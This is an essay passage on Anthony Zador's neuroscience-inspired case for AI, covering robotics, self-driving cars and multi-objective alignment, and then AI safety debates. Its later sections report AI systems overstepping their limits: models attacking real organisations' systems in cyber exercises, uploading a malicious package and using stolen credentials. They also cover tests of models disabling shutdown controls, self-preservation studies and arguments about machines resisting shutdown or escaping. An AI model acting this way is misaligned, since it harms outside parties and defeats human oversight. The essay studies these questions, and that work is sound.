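Zador's published accounts of where attention in AI came from have varied. The 2022 paper described it as "loosely inspired" by attention in the brain, while the 2026 paper lists it beside the convolutional network as a specific insight taken from neuroscience. The 2026 paper cites a 1985 experiment on visual attention and a 2015 paper on machine translation, which show that the two kinds of attention have a similar purpose but not that one led to the other. Zador's remarks in the interview seem more accurate. In Brain Inspired's *COSYNE 2024 Neuro-AI Panel* (2024), recorded in Lisbon, Agüera y Arcas suggested that neuroscientists may yet find multiplications like these in the brain. If they do, neuroscience will have got the idea from AI, which is the direction of influence that Pouget described.

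### Whether scaling will level off

Zador's bet on neuroscience succeeds only if current methods level off before reaching general intelligence. At Stony Brook he argued that they will, saying that a century of better aeroplanes doesn't mean that one will ever fly to the moon. But aeroplanes can't reach the moon because wings need air, and he hasn't identified a similarly definite limit on language models. The rockets that did reach the moon weren't modelled on birds, so even if language models do level off, the next advance may not come from neuroscience.

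Progress in language models had shown no sign of levelling off by late 2026. Zador and his co-authors now accept that scaling "may well continue to produce gains", and they want alternatives ready whether the plateau comes in three years or in fifteen. They base their case more on specific gaps in the models than on a coming plateau. For example, a model generally stops learning when its training ends, whereas a doctor learns from every patient. Longer inputs and access to documents help, but they don't change the model itself.

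Training a language model also takes far more energy than running a brain. Training GPT-3 took over 1,000 megawatt-hours, according to the 2022 paper, and the 2026 paper puts the figure for a frontier model at around 50,000. A brain running on 20 watts would take about 285,000 years to use 50,000 megawatt-hours. But if training is partly "supervised evolution", as Zador suggested in 2019, a fair comparison would also count the energy that evolution used.

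### Why a robot's body matters

The evidence is strongest for the gap in physical action. Researchers can build a body in a physics simulator, which calculates how limbs move when something like muscles pulls on them. They then train a policy, a rule that converts what the body senses into forces on its joints. Zador told Middlebrooks that when his laboratory tried this, he found it remarkably hard to get even a simple agent to walk. A policy that works is fitted to the simulated body, which never quite matches a real robot, so the policy tends to fail when engineers transfer it to one. Roboticists call this the sim-to-real problem. Zador's group ran into a version of it within the simulator. When they changed the simulated body by 10 or 20%, the agent could no longer control it.

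Dogs cope with far greater physical differences. A Chihuahua weighs a few pounds and a Great Dane up to 200, yet the two can interbreed, so Zador reasons that the genetic instructions for their brains must be almost the same. He thinks every animal faces its own sim-to-real problem. The genome's specifications for the brain and body are only loosely linked, so the brain must quickly learn to control whatever body it gets.

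The comparison is a little unfair to the simulated agent, because puppies have weeks to learn in their own bodies, while the agent had to control a changed body using what it had learned in the old one. A fairer test would measure how fast an agent relearns, as Zador's laboratory did when it raised the gravity on its simulated cheetah. Horses support his point better, because ponies and the largest breeds differ about tenfold in weight and their foals walk within a day or two.

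As a remedy, Zador proposes a developmental curriculum, a sequence of easier problems that leads up to the hard one. Researchers would use simulation to look for 10 or 20 sub-problems that an agent can learn one after another in less total time than it takes to learn to walk in one go. A real robot would then go through the same sequence, and at each stage it would have to correct only a small mismatch between the simulated body and its own. The order might come from evolution, and for this Zador recommends Max Bennett's book *A Brief History of Intelligence*, which describes five breakthroughs that each depended on the one before.

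Machine-learning researchers have tried curricula, and many concluded that good ones are too hard to find. By the time you have tried several, you could have trained the system directly. Zador replies that this holds for a problem you solve once, but not for one that you solve again and again with slightly different bodies. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that finding a curriculum takes 100 days and cuts the training of each robot from 10 days to 2. For N robots it pays off when

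100 + 2N < 10N

which is true from the 13th robot onwards. Zador had made no progress on the idea by 2024 and said he would be thrilled if other people pursued it.

He also called the sim-to-real problem "basically unsolved" and said that transfer "doesn't work". That is now too pessimistic for walking, since his 2026 paper reports that learned legged locomotion transfers to natural terrain. Handling objects is still much harder. According to Zador and colleagues, no existing system can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the most capable robot in a typical home is a vacuum cleaner.

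### Self-driving cars and understandable mistakes

Zador's other test case is the self-driving car. The 2022 paper argued that such a car doesn't know that a crate falling off a truck is dangerous unless its training included falling crates. Even then, it might swerve to avoid an empty plastic bag. Companies hoped to deal with rare events by repeatedly collecting ten times more data. Zador compared this with teaching his 14-year-old son to drive. His son had learned to make sense of what he saw long before he started driving, and he improved dramatically after half a dozen outings.

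Zador was also surprised to read in The New York Times that even Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, had a room full of people who helped its cars out of trouble. He recalled that they did so every three to four minutes. He may have confused Waymo with Zoox, a rival owned by Amazon. NextDraft's *Me and My RC* quotes a Times article in which a Zoox technician uses a mouse to draw a route around a construction zone, much like the scene Zador described at Waymo. The Times also found that no company had revealed how often it used such helpers, according to Futurism.

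His figure can't be right for each car in Waymo's current fleet. Waymo (2026) reported about 70 remote agents on duty for 3,000 cars. If every car were on the road and called every three and a half minutes, each agent would get about 12 calls a minute. Waymo said in Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) that the agents give advice and do not directly control the car. But Zador was right that driverless cars still depend on people. Senator Markey's office (2026) investigated seven companies and found that remote staff step in when a car meets an uncertain or dangerous situation. It also complained of a "stunning lack of transparency" about the practice.

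Zador considers the kinds of mistakes AI systems make a more fundamental problem. Even if self-driving cars come to make fewer mistakes than people, he expects us to be disappointed if their mistakes are unlike ours. A car with an excellent record might one day run down a child in the middle of the street whom any driver would have seen. Training a system to run things over as rarely as possible doesn't determine which accidents remain, so two cars with the same accident rate can fail in completely different situations. Zador argues that to get human-like errors, engineers need a system that works as much like a person as possible. When Middlebrooks objected that people are not great drivers, Zador answered that we can mostly agree on which mistakes are reasonable.

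Zador's 2024 remark that self-driving cars "don't work that well" is out of date, since Waymo's cars now crash less often on average than human drivers. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reported the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers, and in 93% fewer that injured pedestrians. An independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

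His prediction about public reaction has proved more accurate. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, another Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt, but on 11 November California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard", and Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide. It continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. An earlier precedent came in 2023, when a car from the rival company Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) cites the Cruise case as an example of how quickly one incident can derail a business.

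The solution may not be a car that works like a person. The regulators want Waymo to show that its cars can respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles, by whatever means. Zador himself wants the cars to resemble human drivers only in part, since he hopes they won't drive drunk or look at their phones. Engineers could instead train the cars to avoid the specific failures that people find inexcusable. Waymo's experience suggests that this is difficult, since its cars kept entering construction zones after similar incidents in May led to corrective measures. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that companies would earn more trust by being open about the technology's limits. If Waymo's figures are right, following Zador's standard by keeping its cars off the road until their mistakes look human would mean more injuries in the meantime.

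## Whether AI systems will have goals of their own

Zador told Middlebrooks in 2024 that he hoped biology would offer insights into three large questions, and that alignment was "in some sense, the most fundamental" of them. He uses the word mainly for balancing many objectives inside one agent, whereas most AI researchers use it for making a system pursue what people intend. The two meanings overlap. Zador wants a robot that washes his dishes, doesn't step on him and does something sensible if the house catches fire, and a robot that balanced those aims badly would also fail to do what he intended.

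### Adding up objectives

Engineers are good at building systems that maximise one well-defined objective function. When they want several objectives, Zador said, they usually multiply each one by a weight and add up the results:

J = λ₁O₁ + λ₂O₂ + …

He called this "a very impoverished way of representing objectives" and said it had proved brittle, though he didn't name a specific failure. If O₁ is food, with a weight of 1, and O₂ is safety, with a weight of 10, then eleven units of food always outweigh one unit of safety, whether the animal is starving or has just eaten. A real animal accepts more risk for a meal when it is hungry, but however hungry it is, it should stop eating and run when a predator is about to catch it.

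An engineer could reply that the weights needn't be constant. If hunger raises the weight on food to 5, three units of food are enough to outweigh one of safety, and an approaching predator could raise the weight on safety to 1,000. Even constant weights allow more flexible behaviour than the example suggests if the system maximises its total reward over a long life. An agent that gets reward only for food will still run from a predator if it can foresee the consequences, because dying would end its supply of food.

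Zador's remaining complaint is that somebody has to find the right weights for every situation and fit each new objective to all the old ones. He thinks some biological architecture lets evolution add new objectives, such as the social drives that people feel as strongly as hunger, so that they interact properly with the existing ones. He said that nobody knows how this works in animals or how to do it in machines. Middlebrooks pointed out that researchers who model the mind as a set of modules had found the coordination harder than the modules themselves, and Zador agreed. He expects that researchers won't see how hard the problem is until they try to build agents with many objectives, just as they didn't see how hard vision was until they tried to build it.

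### Ants and Asimov

Middlebrooks asked why anyone would want a machine with an animal's competing drives. Zador answered that a robot's objectives will undoubtedly be very different from ours, but that it should copy the way animals trade off objectives. Even survival can have a low priority. An ant would rather not die, but it will readily sacrifice itself for its colony. Zador explained this by saying that the ants in a colony are clones. In most species they are sisters, but his point about shared genes still holds.

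He also brought up the novelist Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Roughly, a robot must not harm people, must obey them unless that would cause harm, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. Zador said maybe we need something richer. His complaint about fixed weights suggests why, because a strict ranking is even more rigid. A robot that followed the laws literally would never pick up a knife, because no number of clean dishes could justify even the slightest risk to a person.

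Zador treats survival as one objective among many, with a priority that designers can turn down. But the agent whose only objective was food still ran from the predator, even though it gave survival no weight. The ant example is inconclusive too, because an ant can die without ending its colony. A robot with many identical copies might accept being switched off for the same reason, but it would then have a reason to protect the copies.

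### The article with LeCun

Zador had been much more confident in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, which he and LeCun published in Scientific American on 26 September 2019. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our history as often violent primates. In their view, intelligence is only a means of reaching goals. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems never had to evolve and can serve whatever goals we set. If we had descended from orangutans, which live largely alone, or from elephants, we might not see a link between intelligence and dominance. They thought dominance had more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

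They expected armies to use AI as a weapon, and they worried about lost jobs, growing inequality and failures in critical systems. But they wrote that even in the worst case, robots "will remain under our command".

The argument has a gap, because the fact that evolution produces survival instincts doesn't mean that nothing else can. It is also hard to reconcile with Zador's description of training, from the same year, as partly "supervised evolution". If training works partly like evolution, it might also instil drives, though probably different ones, since natural selection favours animals that survive and reproduce, while training favours networks that score well on the objective function. That difference could shrink if AI systems came to copy themselves and compete. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warn that "evolvable AI" might become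 dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence, according to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026).

### The robot that fetches coffee

LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and a long argument followed. A reader preserved it as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, because these help achieve almost any final goal.

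Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, gave a toy example of a robot that gets reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off before it gets the coffee, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. However small the chance that the person will interfere, the robot's best plan includes pressing the button. Russell stressed that this requires no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

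Zador objected that killing is a risky plan, because people would retaliate. They might also build "protector robots" whose only purpose is to stop other robots from killing people. Neither man wrote out the algebra, but it is short. Let *p* be the probability that the person switches the robot off if it leaves them alone, and *q* the probability that retaliation stops it if it attacks. Its chances of delivering the coffee are

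leave the person alone: 1 − p

attack: 1 − q

so attacking pays only when q is smaller than p. In Russell's example q is zero. If p is 1% and q is 30%, the robot does better to leave the person alone, with a 99% chance of success instead of 70%.

Zador's reply therefore shows that violence isn't automatically the best plan. But the robot still gains from any method of preventing a shutdown that carries a risk below p, and retaliation deters it only while people are able to retaliate. Zador gave an example of a safer method when he wrote that an all-powerful robot could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch, which would work just as well as killing everyone. He meant this as evidence that killing everyone is hardly ever the best solution. Russell answered that he is also trying to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off.

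Zador then compared the killer robot to someone who has to find two numbers that add up to 4 and picks 642 and −638, which is a valid answer but not a natural one. However, a system that maximises an objective function does not favour natural answers unless a preference for them is built in, and Zador's own work on priors is about how to build one in.

LeCun's more direct remedy was to add safeguards to the objective. If the robot receives a penalty of *c* for harming a person, attacking is worthwhile only when p − q is greater than c, so a large enough c rules it out. Shielding the switch harms nobody, so preventing that would need its own term. Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there are too many such caveats to add one by one. In 2019 Zador agreed with most of what LeCun wrote about Russell's concern. Zador's later criticism of objectives built by adding terms is a good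 reason to doubt LeCun's remedy.

LeCun also said that people can correct an objective when it goes wrong. He gave the example of Facebook, his employer, which had stopped maximising clicks. Russell replied that this proved his point, since the company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. The correction worked because the system had no way to resist it. The coffee robot would have as much reason to resist a new objective as to resist being switched off, because either could keep it from fetching the coffee.

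Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who tried to mediate, thought the dispute was mainly about whether people can handle misaligned values. He suggested that Zador and LeCun would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem, while Russell would not. Zador agreed with much of this. He conceded that value alignment, in the usual sense, is important and "not a solved problem". That concession goes well beyond the article, which had treated the choice of goals as something people simply do. He still thought that killer robots distracted from more serious issues, but accepted that they might be a metaphor for all the frightening things the technology could bring.

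Alex Turner, who was working on a mathematical theory of power-seeking at the time, later criticised both sides, though he often agreed with Russell and Bengio. He thought they should have discussed how likely it is, in a particular environment and across a range of possible objectives, that seeking power is the best policy or one that training would produce. Russell had shown that it can be best in one small environment, and Zador had shown that the answer changes with the environment. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly finds that the argument from instrumental convergence needs substantial extra assumptions to show that shutting AI systems down will be catastrophically difficult.

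### Drives for a brain-like machine

The Facebook debate was about machines in general, but Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, is concerned with brain-like ones, which Zador wants people to learn how to build. In Brain Inspired's *BI 151 Steve Byrnes* (2022), he told Middlebrooks that a machine running brain-like algorithms would raise its own safety problem. He thinks that learning in the brain resembles reinforcement learning, with innate drives as the reward function. An algorithm that learns Go becomes extremely good at either winning or losing, depending on which is rewarded. He expects that a brain-like machine would likewise learn to satisfy whatever drives its programmers chose.

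Byrnes cites high-functioning sociopaths, who can plan and get things done without feeling compassion, as evidence that intelligence doesn't bring kindness. Zador and LeCun also separate intelligence from motives, and are reassured that a machine needn't want to dominate. Byrnes worries that it needn't care about anyone either. He thinks a machine without compassion is easier to build, because compassion requires extra code that nobody knows how to write. Even without any desire for freedom, such a machine could have a reason to escape. If it only wanted to invent better solar cells, it could do that better by escaping and gathering resources, much as an adult locked up by eight-year-olds would break out before getting to work. When a listener suggested that a fear of death might help an AI make good choices, Byrnes said that was exactly what he did not want, because the AI might then trick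 people into leaving it on.

Byrnes and Zador disagree about how much of the brain is innate. Byrnes guesses that about 96% of it by volume learns from scratch, and that the hard-wired drives lie mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. But he wants neuroscientists to explain how the genome gives us social instincts, which is nearly the same question Zador wants answered. He restated his case in Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it’s Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* (2025). *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, which announces a revision of his essays, still treats the design of the reward function as unsolved.

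Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscientist who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, gave Patel a possible answer in December 2025, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. Marblestone would feel ashamed if he misdescribed LeCun's theory on a podcast and LeCun heard it, even though evolution can't have built in any concept of podcasts or famous scientists. On Byrnes's theory, the older parts of the brain contain simple detectors and reflexes, such as flinching from something small and dark that scuttles towards you. Other parts learn to predict when those reflexes will fire. These predictors draw on everything the person knows, so eventually the word "spider" is enough to activate a predictor. The genome needs to specify only the reflex and the learning rule, and experience supplies the rest.

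This would suit a small genome, because a reward function can be very short. Marblestone also cited surveys of mouse brain cells that found many more cell types in these older regions than in the cortex, as one would expect if evolution had wired them in detail. He called the theory speculative. It would explain part of what puzzles Zador, namely how evolution can attach a new drive to things an animal learns about later, but not how the brain settles conflicts between drives.

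The theory also suggests a risk in copying animals selectively. Marblestone, summarising Byrnes, said that a machine probably needs far fewer drives to be capable than to have human-like ethics. Curiosity might be nearly enough to make it capable. Engineers who copied only the features of the brain that improved performance could therefore build a very capable machine that lacked the social drives. Zador wants to copy how animals trade off objectives, but not the objectives themselves, which leaves open where a machine's concern for people would come from.

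### What AI models did in 2025 and 2026

In 2019 LeCun said that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that arguing about the dangers was like arguing about the sex of angels. Companies now run language models as agents that work for hours without supervision, so there is some evidence to examine.

The most detailed account comes from an assessment that Anthropic published on 9 September 2026. Its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems in four incidents during cybersecurity exercises. Claude's task was to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional target's machine. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

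Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It decided to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. It needed an account to do this, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number. When that failed, it found a free email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a real security company's database.

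LeCun had argued that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than built-in ones. Here a long chain of instrumental goals kept a model going through repeated setbacks, although nobody had built in a drive for money, accounts or power. This is close to Russell's point. But Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, cooperated with each other or tried to evade oversight, and in some cases they tried to stop the task. That fits Zador and LeCun's claim that AI systems don't come with a drive to dominate. The incidents offer support for both sides of the 2019 debate, which suggests that an inborn drive was the wrong thing to look for.

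Anthropic blamed biased reasoning and recklessness, meaning that the models kept trying to finish the task even when this could cause harm. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It became much less likely to proceed when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

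This is Anthropic's judgement of its own products, and the company has already revised it once. In July it said the models apparently attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation, but it later regretted relying so heavily on what the models wrote. It has since given METR, a research group, access for an independent investigation. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately left internet access on.

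Controlled tests give a better idea of how common instrumental behaviour is. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models realistic computing tasks with an official procedure and a shortcut that was usually against the rules, such as taking another team's budget or disabling shutdown controls. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%, and two models accounted for about two-thirds of the cases. The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the official procedure could not complete the task. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. If models generally sought resources or survival, the cases should have been spread more evenly. The models seem more likely to have broken rules because the rules kept them from completing the task, although the researchers caution that an action's cause can't be inferred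 from the action itself.

Tests of self-preservation are especially hard to interpret. A model may keep itself running because that helps with its task, because its instructions conflict, or because it is imitating something people have written. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that critics have said conflicting instructions may explain one well-known report of shutdown resistance. Imitation was not part of the 2019 debate. A system that learns from human writing can pick up the habits of evolved creatures even though it did not evolve itself.

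In these incidents, Zador's meaning of alignment is also close to the usual one. The models had to balance finishing an exercise against avoiding harm to outsiders, and they gave the exercise far too much weight. Training seems able to shift that balance. When Anthropic recreated the conditions in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning, but could not identify a single root cause.
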